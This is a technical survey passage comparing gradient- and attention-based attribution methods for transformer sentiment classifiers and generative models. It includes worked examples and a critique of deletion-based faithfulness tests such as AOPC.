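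Eggen and colleagues use the same products, but one version of their method keeps only the classification token's row. In the example, the sum for "not" falls from 2.4 to 0.8, and the sum for "dull" falls to zero because its only positive product was in the row for "not". They describe the results as Shapley values of a game in which the value of a set of words is the sum of their entries. Each word's Shapley value in this game is its own entry, so the Shapley calculation adds nothing to this version.

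### Relevance propagation across layers

Grad-SAM averages over the layers without accounting for whether information could pass from one to the next. The method of Chefer and colleagues traces information through the layers, from the words to the classification token.

Chefer and colleagues' method begins with layer-wise relevance propagation, which Arras and colleagues used on a text CNN. Transformers make this difficult in two places. At a skip connection, two large numbers can nearly cancel out, which inflates their relevances just as it inflated the scores of two words in a filter. In self-attention, the network multiplies the attention weights by the values, and dividing the relevance between these two inputs doesn't generally preserve the total. The method rescales the relevances at both places to keep their total constant and each one within bounds.

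This gives a relevance $R_{ij}$ for every attention weight. The method multiplies it by the gradient, removes negative products, averages over the heads and adds the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the skip connection. It then multiplies the matrices of all layers. With the layers numbered from the input,

$$\bar{A}^{l} = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{m=1}^{H}\left(G^{lm}\odot R^{lm}\right)^{+}, \qquad C = \bar{A}^{L}\cdots\bar{A}^{2}\,\bar{A}^{1}$$

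where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry and $+$ means replacing negative numbers with zero. The classification token's row of $C$ contains the word scores.

Suppose the relevances in "not dull" equal the attention weights, so the products are the same as before. In layer 2, the classification token's row of $\bar{A}^2$ is then 1.2, 0.6, 0. Multiplying it by $\bar{A}^1$ gives "not" a score of 1.2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 1.4 = 1.08. "Dull" gets 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, all of it through the position of "not".

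The largest product in the Grad-SAM calculation, 1.2, came from "not" influencing the position of "dull" in layer 1. It has no effect here because the entry for "dull" in layer 2 was negative, and the method had set it to zero before multiplying. This could discard important information, since "not" may well work by making the vector at "dull" less negative, and removing negative values at every layer hides that kind of negation.

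An older method, attention rollout, multiplies the attention matrices in a similar way but doesn't use gradients, so it gives the same map for every class. Chefer and colleagues criticise it for highlighting irrelevant tokens and for mixing support for a class with evidence against it.

Wall and colleagues also compared their method with a version of Grad-CAM. The best way they found to apply Grad-CAM was to use the classification token's attention in the last layer as the feature map, leaving out its attention to itself. The usual method for such maps treats each head as a filter and averages its gradients over the words. In the example, the gradients for "not" and "dull" are 2 and −1, which average 0.5. Multiplying the attention weights by this average gives 0.15 for "not" and 0.25 for "dull", so "dull" ranks as the strongest support for the positive label despite its negative gradient.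 Multiplying each weight by its own gradient would give 0.6 and −0.5. A poor result for this baseline may therefore be due to the adaptation, and other versions of Grad-CAM could do better or worse.

### AttCAT

Qiang and colleagues work with the token vectors as well as the attention weights. AttCAT multiplies each vector by its gradient, number by number, then weights the result by attention and adds up the layers. Written as a single score per token, this is

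$$s_i = \sum_{l=1}^{L} a^l_i \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial h^l_{i,k}}\, h^l_{i,k}$$

where $a_i^l$ is the attention weight of token $i$ in layer $l$, averaged over the heads. Like HiResCAM, the method combines each value with the gradient at the same position, which avoids the averaging flaw. It has no cut at zero, because Qiang and colleagues want to show whether a word counts for or against the class.

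They motivate the formula by assuming that the logit is a linear function of all the final vectors. For a classifier with a classification token, the derivation above shows that the gradient is zero for every word. Their heat map for "i do not like this movie" shows exactly this. BERT labelled the sentence negative, and positive scores mean support for that label.

| | i | do | not | like | this | movie |
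|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | −0.06 | −0.03 | 0.19 | −0.20 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Fifth layer | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Last layer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sum over all 12 layers | −0.16 | 0.08 | 0.72 | −0.37 | −0.27 | −0.14 |

The scores become small some layers before the end. Qiang and colleagues attribute this to the vectors becoming more alike. The zero gradient is a simpler explanation for the last layer, and it may account for part of the earlier decline, since few layers remain in which the classification token can draw on the words.

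In the total, "not" supports the negative label most strongly and "like" counts against it, as an English reader would expect. In the fifth layer, however, "like" supports the negative label more strongly than "not" does. This isn't necessarily an error, because by then the vector at "like" may contain enough information from "not" to represent something closer to "not like". The total of −0.27 for "this" is harder to explain.

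Adding up the scores across layers ranks the words but doesn't divide the logit among them. In a linear network without constants, gradient times value, summed over all tokens including the classification token, would equal the logit in every layer, so adding up twelve layers would count it twelve times. Multiplying by the attention weight changes the scores further. This is a heuristic, because the weight describes how the layer produced its vectors, while the gradient already covers what the later layers do with them.

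The formula also doesn't specify which attention weight to use for a token, and each layer has a matrix of them. The average of row $i$ is always $1/N$, so it can't distinguish one word from another. A useful weight would have to come from column $i$, which shows how much attention the word receives, or from the classification token's row.

### Contrast-CAT

In the review "It is very slow", which BERT labelled negative, AttCAT failed to mark "slow" as important. Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, blame features of the vectors that have nothing to do with the class. Their remedy is to subtract a vector from another text before multiplying by the gradient:

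$$s_i = \sum_{l=1}^{L} a^l_i \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial h^l_{i,k}}\left(h^l_{i,k} - r^l_{i,k}\right)$$

The reference vector $\mathbf{r}_i^l$ comes from a training text that the model scores below 0.001 for the class. For example, to explain a negative label, the method uses a review that the model classifies as positive with near certainty.

Suppose that in one layer the vectors are (5, 0) for "it" and (3, 1) for "slow", and the gradient is (1, 1) at both positions. Ignoring attention, gradient times value gives 5 for "it" and 4 for "slow". If the reference has the vectors (5, 0) and (3, 0) at these positions, subtracting them first changes the scores to 0 and 1. "Slow" now ranks first because the subtraction removes the large first number in each vector, which was the same in both texts.

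These numbers were chosen to make the subtraction work. In practice, the fourth token of one review may have little to do with the fourth token of another. If the reference has "delightful" where the review has "is", "is" could look like evidence for the negative label. Han and colleagues therefore use 30 references per class and make a separate map with each. For each map, they delete the highest-scored tokens one by one and measure the average fall in the predicted probability. They discard maps whose average fall is less than one standard deviation above the mean across maps, and average the rest to get the final map. If these falls were normally distributed, about five of the 30 maps would remain.

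Because a deletion test helps to build the map, good results on later deletion tests partly result from this selection. They are weaker evidence than they would be for a method built without such a test.

Subtracting a reference also changes what a score's sign means, as it did for the filter scores of Zhao and colleagues. A negative score means only that the word's vector supports the class less than the reference vector does.

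| Method | Quantities it multiplies | Combination of layers | Negative contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-SAM | Attention and its positive gradient | Average | Removed |
| Chefer and colleagues | Relevance of attention and its gradient | Matrix product | Removed |
| AttCAT | Vector, its gradient and attention | Sum | Kept |
| Contrast-CAT | Vector minus reference, gradient and attention | Sum | Kept, relative to the references |

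Running either of the first two methods again for the opposite class would reveal some counter-evidence. In the "not dull" example, reversing the sign of the logit would give "dull" a Grad-SAM score of (0.4 + 0.9 + 0.5)/6 = 0.30. The word would then appear on both maps, with a score of 0.07 for the positive label and 0.30 for the negative one.

### One name for many computations

Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a related method to vision transformers. Of these, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, even though those methods don't specify which part of a transformer should replace the feature maps. Another 17 cited only a software library, and 13 cited nothing on Grad-CAM. Only 26 justified their adaptation or explicitly relied on earlier work that did, and those 26 papers contained 13 different methods.

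The first difference is the choice of feature map. Wall and colleagues list six candidates within each layer, including the token vectors before attention, the attention weights, each head's output and the output of the small network that follows. The gradients can come from the patches or the classification token. In a transformer with 12 layers, these choices alone give 6 × 12 × 2 = 144 maps for a single picture and class.

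For a photograph of a terrier, some of these maps highlighted the dog, others its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Maps from the middle layers often looked more plausible than those from the last layer. Wall and colleagues don't claim that any of the maps is the most faithful. They warn that researchers could pick the most convincing map, even unintentionally, and that readers could not reproduce it if told only "we used Grad-CAM".

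The audit covers only vision papers, so it can't show how common the problem is in research on text. But BERT offers the same choices, except that the tokens don't need to be rearranged into a grid. Instead, a study may have to combine the scores of tokens that belong to the same word.

### What a text study has to report

A study of a text classifier should name the layer it used, since a word's score can change sign between layers, as it did for "like". It should also identify the tensor, or array of numbers, used as the feature maps. Token vectors and attention weights can lead to different word rankings because they describe different parts of the computation. If the study uses attention weights, it should state whether a word's score comes from its row or its column in the attention matrix.

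The target score matters even when there are only two classes. Suppose that a classifier has separate logits for positive and negative, $S_+$ and $S_-$, and gives the positive label a probability $p$. The gradient of $p$ with respect to any number $x$ in the network is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x} = p\,(1-p)\,\frac{\partial (S_+ - S_-)}{\partial x}$$

Using the probability therefore explains the difference between the logits, whereas using $S_+$ explains only one of them. Using the probability also makes maps harder to compare, because the scores shrink as the classifier becomes more certain. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.065 at a probability of 93% and 0.001 at 99.9%. Rescaling each map hides this but doesn't change the order of the words. The report should also specify whether the target is the predicted or the true class.

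Pooling means any averaging or summing that reduces the numbers to one score per word. Averaging the gradients before multiplying made "dull" the strongest support for a positive label, while multiplying entry by entry made it evidence against that label. The result can also depend on whether the average includes the classification token.

Finally, researchers who remove negative values should report at which step they do so. If two heads give a word scores of 3 and −5, adding the scores and then setting negative values to zero gives 0, but setting negative values to zero before adding gives 3. Wall and colleagues describe variants of Grad-CAM that use each order.

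Grad-SAM multiplies the attention weights by the positive gradients of the predicted class's logit and averages the products over all layers and heads. It then scores each token by summing these averages over the attention the token receives, excluding special tokens.

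## Generative models that name the sentiment

A BERT classifier has an output layer with one logit for each sentiment label. Many developers now do without that layer and ask a large language model for the label in words. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han et al., 2026) lists sentiment analysis among the frequent uses of these models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) uses a typical prompt, which asks the model to classify the text that follows and to respond only with the single word "Positive" or "Negative".

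The model writes its answer one token at a time. To choose the first token, it takes the final vector $\mathbf{y}$ at the last position of the prompt and multiplies it by a learned vector $\mathbf{w}_v$ for each token $v$ in its vocabulary:

$$z_v = \mathbf{w}_v\cdot\mathbf{y}, \qquad p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

In effect, every token in the model's vocabulary is a class with its own logit, and the two sentiment labels are two classes among many thousands. Anyone computing an attribution has to specify which of these logits it explains.

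### Choosing the target

The attribution target should be the token that the model actually produced, since "Positive", "positive" and the same word with a space in front are usually three different tokens. If the model splits a label into several tokens, the first one usually determines the answer, and an attribution for a later token would mostly show that the model was finishing a word.

The next choice is whether to use the token's logit, its probability or the difference between its logit and the rival label's. Suppose a model receives the instruction above with the review "predictable but charming" and answers "Positive". For simplicity, its vocabulary contains only the two label tokens and "The", which could begin a full sentence. This table gives invented logits for the whole prompt and for two versions with words removed.

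| Words removed | Positive | Negative | The | Probability of "Positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6 | 4 | 87% |
| "predictable" (review) | 7 | 3 | 4 | 94% |
| "single word" (instruction) | 5 | 3 | 7 | 12% |

If a word's score is the amount by which the target falls without it, the three targets give different results:

| Target | "predictable" | "single word" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Positive" | +1 | +3 |
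| Logit of "Positive" minus logit of "Negative" | −2 | 0 |
| Probability of "Positive" | −7 points | +75 points |

"Predictable" raises both labels' logits, but it raises the negative one more. It is therefore evidence for the positive label when the target is the positive logit alone, and evidence against it when the target is the positive logit minus the negative one. A developer who wants to know why the model preferred one label to the other needs the difference. The probability depends mostly on "single word" here, because those words make the model answer with a label at all.

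For a gradient method, the usual form of the third target is the logarithm of the probability. Its gradient with respect to any number $x$ in the network is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_+}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial z_+}{\partial x} - \sum_v p_v\,\frac{\partial z_v}{\partial x}$$

This target compares the positive label with a weighted average over the whole vocabulary. It ranks the words in the same order as the logit difference when the two labels have nearly all the probability, as in a two-class classifier, but the rankings can differ when the model might well answer in some other form.

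### Words of the instruction

The instruction is part of the input, so an attribution method also scores its words. Taking the difference between the labels removed the effect of "single word" in the example, but it wouldn't remove the effect of an instruction that favours one label, such as "Is this review negative?" The instruction also contains both possible answers, and the model may raise a label's logit partly by copying the label from the instruction. With Llama, Huang and Chan also add the markers that open the model's turn, which are input tokens too, because the model might not answer in the requested format without them.

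Researchers can leave the instruction's scores out of the heat map, but rescaling the remaining scores then hides how much they left out. Suppose the instruction has a total score of 8 and the only two scored words in the review have 1.5 and 0.5. Those words make up 15% and 5% of the total. Without the instruction, they make up 75% and 25%, and the review appears to explain the whole prediction. Reporting the instruction's total separately would avoid this.

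### Jacobian Scopes

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, propose a family of gradient methods in which the choice of target is explicit. They differentiate the final vector $\mathbf{y}$ with respect to the embedding $\mathbf{x}_t$ of each input token. The result is the Jacobian $\mathbf{J}_t = \partial\mathbf{y}/\partial\mathbf{x}_t$, a table of the rates at which each number in $\mathbf{y}$ changes with each number in the embedding. Computing the full table would be slow, so the method picks a direction $\mathbf{v}$ and computes only

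$$\text{Influence}_t = \lVert \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{J}_t \rVert_2$$

A single backward pass gives this number for every token. It measures how far a tiny change of fixed size in the token's embedding could move $\mathbf{y}$ along $\mathbf{v}$.

Semantic Scope sets $\mathbf{v}$ to the vector $\mathbf{w}_v$ of one output token and so explains that token's logit. This is the same calculation as the gradient saliency that Yuan and colleagues tested on convolutional networks, where it found far fewer opinion words than the CAM formula did. Temperature Scope uses the direction of $\mathbf{y}$ itself, because the length of $\mathbf{y}$ controls how strongly the probability concentrates on a few tokens. Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to $\mathbf{y}$ would alter the whole probability distribution most. That direction is the leading eigenvector of

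$$\mathbf{F} = \mathbf{W}^{\top}\left(\mathrm{diag}(\mathbf{p}) - \mathbf{p}\mathbf{p}^{\top}\right)\mathbf{W}$$

where the rows of $\mathbf{W}$ are the vectors $\mathbf{w}_v$ and $\mathbf{p}$ holds the probabilities.

Fisher Scope suits a two-label prompt better than its general definition suggests. If "Positive" has probability $p$ and "Negative" has practically all the rest, the formula reduces to

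$$\mathbf{F} = p\,(1-p)\,(\mathbf{w}_+-\mathbf{w}_-)(\mathbf{w}_+-\mathbf{w}_-)^{\top}$$

Its leading direction is then $\mathbf{w}_+-\mathbf{w}_-$, so Fisher Scope explains the difference between the two logits without anyone having to specify the labels.

None of the Scopes gives a signed score, though. Suppose the gradient of the logit difference is (3, 4) at both "charming" and "predictable", and their embeddings are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Gradient times value gives 3 and −3, but the influence is 5 for both words, and swapping the two labels would leave it at 5. A Scope map of a review therefore can't separate evidence for a sentiment from evidence against it.

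Liu and colleagues tested the methods on six models with roughly one to four billion parameters and on two tasks, predicting the last word of a passage and translating from German to English. They set the embeddings of the highest-scored tokens to zero and measured how far the log-probability of the correct token fell. The best Scope did significantly better than the best older method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, and significantly worse in one. The margins are often small. For the smallest Llama model on the word prediction task, the change was −1.32 for Fisher Scope, −1.28 for gradient times input and −0.26 for random scores. A sentiment prompt usually limits the model to two answers, which neither task does, so the results are only indirect evidence about sentiment labels.

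Liu and colleagues found raised scores for early tokens in one of their examples. They attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of transformers to give the first tokens a lot of attention whatever they are. In a sentiment prompt that begins with an instruction, those tokens would belong to the instruction.

### Activation times gradient

Jacobian Scopes use gradients without multiplying them by activations, so they have only half of the CAM recipe. Grad-ELLM, the method that Huang and Chan introduce, has both halves. It works on decoder-only models such as Llama and Mistral, in which each position can draw only on earlier positions. In a given layer, the score of token $i$ is

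$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c \frac{\partial z}{\partial o_c}\,\lambda_i\, v_{i,c}\Big)$$

Here $z$ is the logit of the answer token, $\mathbf{o}$ is the attention output at the last position, $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the value vector of token $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the weight that token receives. With ordinary attention weights, this is the same product Grad-SAM uses, restricted to the row for the last position. The method sums the scores from several layers.

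But Grad-ELLM replaces the ordinary attention weights with the similarities between query and keys, rescaled so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. For similarities of 6, 3 and 0, softmax would give weights of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002, whereas the rescaling gives 1, 0.5 and 0. The second token now has half the weight of the first, although the layer took very little from it. Huang and Chan want the map to include tokens that resemble the attended one and probably carry similar information. Ordinary Grad-CAM does much the same when it gives a score to "good" although max pooling selected "wonderful".

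Huang and Chan tested Grad-ELLM on 2,000 IMDb reviews and 2,000 SST sentences. One test blanked tokens at random, with a higher chance for higher-scored ones, and measured how much the output distribution changed. On IMDb, Grad-ELLM scored 0.437 and 0.436 for the two models, compared with 0.412 and 0.420 for random scores. On SST, it scored barely higher than random scores for one model (0.315 against 0.312) and lower for the other (0.431 against 0.466). On the reverse test, which tends to keep the high-scored tokens, it beat random scores for both models on both datasets. These results may slightly overstate the method's performance, because Huang and Chan used the same measures to choose the number of layers for each dataset and model.

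The paper's example from a negative review is more encouraging. Grad-ELLM marked the phrase "very little positive", while other methods tended to mark only "positive" or a nearby word. As with the heat maps for convolutional networks, this makes the map more plausible but doesn't show that it is more faithful.

### A direction for sentiment

Grad-ELLM derives its weights from the gradient for one answer. Another approach looks for weights that represent sentiment in general. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues did this with GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of generative models, in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023). They filled a one-line film review with either positive or negative words and collected the model's vectors at the adjectives. The simplest of their five methods subtracts the average vector for negative adjectives from the average for positive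 ones. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the five methods found similar directions, with cosine similarities from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means the same direction.

For a direction $\mathbf{d}$ of length 1, the sentiment activation at position $i$ is

$$a_i = \mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i = \sum_k d_k\, h_{i,k}$$

This has the same form as the CAM formula, with the numbers in $\mathbf{d}$ as the filter weights. Tigges and colleagues coloured texts by these values, and the colours can change from layer to layer. In "You never fail", the activation at "fail" is negative in the first layers and positive later, once the vector at "fail" includes information from "never". Across 27 examples of negation, the sign flipped in 78% to 100%, depending on how they found the direction.

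To test whether the model uses the direction, Tigges and colleagues took pairs of SST phrases with opposite sentiment and exchanged only this one component:

$$\mathbf{h}_i' = \mathbf{h}_i + (a_i^{\text{other}} - a_i)\,\mathbf{d}$$

The exchange flipped the model's answer in 53.5% of cases for the best direction and 0.6% for a random one. The best direction came from the only one of the five methods that searches for the largest effect on the output. Directions from the other four flipped 12% to 17% of the answers.

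Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, looked for a direction that represents sentiment in Llama, Mistral and Gemma. They used 3,536 short texts that describe the same events with good or bad outcomes, in different tones and for different audiences. The average difference between the representations of positive and negative texts pointed in nearly the same direction for new events as for the events used to find it, with median cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.98. But this direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference between a single positive text and its negative counterpart.

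Both results can hold because averaging cancels whatever varies between pairs. If two pairs have the differences (1, 2) and (1, −2), their average is (1, 0), but that direction accounts for only a fifth of the squared length of each difference. Du and colleagues found that the remainder partly reflects tone and audience. When they steered Llama's outputs along the tone components, 98.7% of the outputs kept the requested sentiment. This qualifies the claim that one direction mostly captures sentiment, but exchanging that direction can still change the label, because even a small component can determine it.

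### Why a comma can score highly

Tigges and colleagues also removed the direction altogether. They used SST sentences that contained a comma and that a Pythia model had labelled correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the direction at every token and layer lowered accuracy to 62%, where chance is 50%. Removing it only at the commas lowered accuracy to 82%, so by this measure the commas account for nearly half of the direction's effect. Their share is only about a quarter when measured by the logit difference between the labels, which fell by 71% when the direction was removed everywhere and by 18% when it was removed only at the commas.

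Commas have no sentiment of their own, so this information must come from other words. In another experiment, with stories about people who love or hate parties, full stops mattered more the further the relevant phrase was from the end of the prompt. With 22 irrelevant tokens after the phrase, changing the vectors at the full stops had 1.15 times the effect of changing those in the phrase.

A map of these internal vectors would highlight the punctuation, even if changing the punctuation in the input would not affect the prediction. Suppose the sentiment activation is −4 at "hated" and 0 at the comma after it. The first layer copies the −4 to the comma, and the answer is the average of the two positions, −4. An internal map gives each position half of the credit. Replacing "hated" with "loved", which has a value of +4, changes both positions to +4 and flips the answer. Replacing the comma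 with a dash that collects the same information changes nothing, so "hated" is the input word responsible for the whole result.

When Tigges and colleagues changed the commas in the stories, they had to hold the attention weights fixed, because the model could otherwise have attended to other tokens. A comma can therefore store important information in one run of the network and still be replaceable in the text. A heat map depends on where the method takes its gradients. Jacobian Scopes differentiate with respect to the embeddings, so they trace relayed sentiment back to "hated". Grad-ELLM uses value vectors inside the network and may attribute the sentiment to the comma.

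### Words the model names itself

A user can also ask a generative model which words led to its label. The model generates its answer after the label, with the label already in its context, and the steps that produce the answer need not depend on the computation that produced the label. The model could list the words that a person would consider relevant, and the list would then be plausible even if other words had led to the label.

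*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to connect such answers to attribution scores. An attribution method finds the word that most influenced the model's prediction, and the researchers train the model on an explanation built from that word. They score these constructed explanations and the models' original ones for faithfulness on 1,000 tweets from Sentiment140, a sentiment dataset. They call the constructed explanations "pseudo-faithful" because nobody has a set of truly faithful ones to train on. A model trained this way may learn to imitate the attribution method, including its mistakes, so later agreement between the two would not be independent confirmation.

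The choice of target also matters when comparing an untrained model's list with attribution scores. If asked why it labelled "predictable but charming" positive, a model would presumably name "charming" and not "single word" from the instruction, although the instruction had a large effect on the probability. A fair comparison would use attribution scores for the logit difference and consider only words from the review. It would also need to allow for chance, since two random lists of three words from a 20-word review share 0.45 words on average. Even a large overlap could occur just because both lists favour obvious opinion words. If the lists differ, the comparison alone can't show which is wrong, because the attribution scores are also an estimate.

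## Testing whether the highlighted words drive the prediction

If a prediction depends on the highlighted words, removing them should change it. A deletion test measures how much it changes. The reverse test keeps only the highlighted words and checks whether the model still predicts the same label. Both tests evaluate the map using the model's behaviour, so nobody has to decide which words look right.

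### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let $p_c(x)$ be the probability that a classifier gives the predicted class $c$ for the text $x$, and let $r_k$ be the $k$ words with the highest scores. Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability after removing these words. Sufficiency is the fall after removing all the others:

$$\text{comp}(k) = p_c(x) - p_c(x \setminus r_k), \qquad \text{suff}(k) = p_c(x) - p_c(r_k)$$

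A good map has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

In an invented example, a classifier labels "dull plot but wonderful acting" positive with 90% probability. Two attribution methods agree on the top two words but rank them in opposite order.

| | Method A: "wonderful", "acting" | Method B: "acting", "wonderful" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability without the top word | 31% | 85% |
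| Probability without the top two | 21% | 21% |
| Comprehensiveness for one and two words | 59 and 69 points | 5 and 69 points |
| Average comprehensiveness | 64 points | 37 points |
| Probability with only the top word | 95% | 62% |
| Sufficiency for one word | −5 points | 28 points |

The methods tie when the test removes two words, although A clearly has the better ranking. Researchers therefore often average over several values of $k$:

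$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{comp}(k)$$

AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". The curve plots the remaining probability against the number of deleted words, and the area under it corresponds to the average remaining probability, which is 26% for A and 53% for B. Subtracting these from 90% gives AOPCs of 64 and 37 points, so a smaller area under the curve means a higher AOPC.

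Method A's sufficiency is negative because keeping only "wonderful" also removes "dull". Neither measure shows whether a method scored "dull" correctly as counter-evidence. Testing that requires deleting the lowest-scored words first. Here, deleting "dull" would raise the probability from 90% to 98%.

The drop in probability also depends on how certain the classifier was before the deletion. Removing "wonderful" lowers the difference between the two logits by 3. In a review that starts at 99.9% instead of 90%, the same change would lower the probability by only two points. A method can therefore have a lower AOPC on one dataset than on another just because the classifier is more certain on the first.

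### Word deletion in a text CNN

*Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) proposed word deletion for comparing attribution methods for text. Its network sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics, so the results don't concern sentiment, but the design was close to Kim's. The network had 800 two-word filters, max pooling and a linear output layer.

They "deleted" a word by replacing its embedding with zeros, which leaves its neighbours in place and can have a different effect from removing the word. The filter that gave "'m not pleased" a value of 4.24 would give it 2.59 + 5.05 = 7.64 with "not" set to zero. If "not" were removed, "'m" and "pleased" would be adjacent, and the window would take in another word on one side.

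In the first experiment, Arras and colleagues took posts that the network had classified correctly and deleted words in order of their score for the true topic, highest first. Accuracy fell fastest when the scores came from layer-wise relevance propagation, more slowly with squared gradients, and slowest when they deleted words at random.

The second experiment took posts that the network had misclassified and deleted the words with the lowest scores first. With relevance propagation, accuracy rose, so the words with negative scores had contributed to the errors. Squared gradients did worse than random deletion. A square is never negative, so the lowest scores belong to words with little influence in either direction. Methods that set negative values to zero have a similar problem on this test, because they can't rank words by how strongly they count against a class.

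### Grad-SAM on film reviews

Barkan and colleagues ran both kinds of test on Grad-SAM, using BERT classifiers for SST, IMDB and two datasets for other tasks. For the keeping test, they kept the top 20% of tokens in SST sentences and the top 30% in IMDB reviews, and masked the rest. They measured the result by F1, which combines the share of a class's predictions that are correct with the share of its texts that the classifier finds. For the deletion test, they masked the top 20% and recorded how far accuracy fell.

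| Scores based on | IMDB: F1 with top tokens only | SST: fall in accuracy | IMDB: fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention × positive gradient (Grad-SAM) | 0.949 | 19.5 points | 6.5 points |
| Positive gradient of attention | 0.946 | 17.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Attention × gradient, negatives kept | 0.743 | 15.2 points | 5.2 points |
| Classification token's attention | 0.941 | 16.5 points | 5.5 points |
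| Gradient | 0.933 | 16.0 points | 5.0 points |
| Attention, all layers and heads | 0.837 | 11.3 points | 4.7 points |

Grad-SAM scores highest in every column, but only slightly higher than positive gradients alone. Most of the benefit comes from removing the negative gradients. F1 on IMDB was 0.957 with the full reviews, so several different methods could discard 70% of a review while barely lowering F1. Reviewers repeat their opinion in many places in a long review, which also explains why masking a fifth of the tokens lowered accuracy so little.

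Barkan and colleagues call the deletion measure AOPC, but they report it for a single cutoff and count changes in accuracy. A method therefore scores no higher for ranking the most important token first, or for a deletion that lowers a probability from 99% to 60%. They also didn't compare against random deletions. Masking four random tokens in a 20-token sentence would probably change some predictions, so it isn't clear how much of the 19.5 points is due to Grad-SAM's choice of tokens.

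### Contrast-CAT and its baselines

Han and colleagues tested Contrast-CAT on BERT with four sentiment datasets: SST, IMDB, Amazon reviews, and Yelp reviews. They used 2,000 texts from each except SST, whose test set is smaller. They deleted between 10% and 90% of the tokens, starting with the highest-scoring tokens in one version of the test and the lowest-scoring in another. A good method should produce a large fall in probability in the first version and a small fall in the second. The table shows the areas they report for some of the 12 methods. TIS, which was often the closest competitor, masks groups of tokens and measures how the output changes.

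| Method | SST, highest first | SST, lowest first | IMDB, highest first | IMDB, lowest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast-CAT | 0.654 | 0.147 | 0.738 | 0.047 |
| TIS | 0.463 | 0.252 | 0.618 | 0.135 |
| AttCAT | 0.461 | 0.205 | 0.644 | 0.119 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.432 | 0.215 | 0.458 | 0.061 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.386 | 0.249 | 0.335 | 0.158 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.356 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.118 |
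| Attention × gradient | 0.109 | 0.681 | 0.075 | 0.709 |

A second measure is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability after deletion to the probability before it. This should be negative whenever the probability falls, but all the values in the paper's tables are positive, so they are presumably rescaled. Contrast-CAT also scores best on this measure.

Much of Contrast-CAT's lead over TIS comes from discarding maps that do badly on a deletion test built into the method. With this step, its AOPC averages 0.696 over the four datasets, compared with 0.534 for TIS. Without it, the average falls to 0.556, which reduces the lead from 0.162 to 0.022.

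The selected maps identify tokens whose removal changes the prediction, but the gain on this test doesn't show that the maps would do equally well on other kinds of tests, such as replacing words or planting a known cue in the text.

Barkan and colleagues found that Grad-SAM did better than attention alone, but Han and colleagues found that attention did better on all four datasets when they removed the highest-scored tokens first. The attention baselines differ, since Han and colleagues used attention from the last layer only.

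The last row of the table suggests another explanation, which is that multiplying attention by its gradient may rank the tokens in reverse. The method seems to give very poor results because deleting its highest-scored tokens hardly affects the prediction, while deleting its lowest-scored ones affects it a lot. A good ranking would produce the same pattern if it were turned upside down. Reversing the token order would swap the two versions of the test and give the method an average AOPC of 0.689, almost the same as Contrast-CAT's 0.696.

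A reversed sign could produce this pattern, for instance if the code took the gradient of the training loss, which falls as the predicted class's score rises. This mistake would damage Grad-SAM in particular, because the method would discard the gradients it should keep. It's unclear from the paper whether this happened. But in tests by Barkan and colleagues, the same product of attention and gradient did much better than attention alone on SST, so a truly reversed ranking is unlikely.

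Results also vary between models. Han and colleagues repeated the tests with DistilBERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Llama-2, and Contrast-CAT had the highest AOPC on all four sentiment datasets with every model. AttCAT was much less consistent. On IMDB, its AOPC was 0.644 with BERT but 0.043 with GPT-2. With GPT-2, deleting the tokens AttCAT scored lowest had a far larger effect (0.679) than deleting those it scored highest. A developer who chose AttCAT for its BERT results would have got nearly useless rankings for GPT-2.

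### Agreement with human rationales

*ERASER* (2019) is a benchmark that combines existing datasets in which annotators marked the passages supporting each label. One contains film reviews labelled by sentiment. The overlap between a model's highlighted words and the marked passages measures plausibility. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure faithfulness, because they depend on the model's predictions, not on the marked passages.

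The words a person marks as evidence can easily differ from the words a classifier uses. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, give the example of the surname Kolstad, which occurs 13 times in a collection of newsgroup posts, 11 of them in posts about electronics. One attribution method highlighted the name as evidence for that topic, but the human annotator didn't mark it. Scoring the method by its overlap with the annotator's words would count the highlight as a mistake, although a classifier could well have learned the name as a cue.

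*Learning to Explain*, from January 2026, compared CAM and Grad-CAM with other methods on this kind of overlap. It also introduced ExpNet, a small network that uses BERT's attention weights to predict which tokens people would mark. For the test on SST, ExpNet learned from rationales for two other tasks, and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote some of those rationales. Two people marked the test sentences.

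| Method | SST | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| Chefer and colleagues, later method | 0.350 | 0.391 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.327 | 0.362 |
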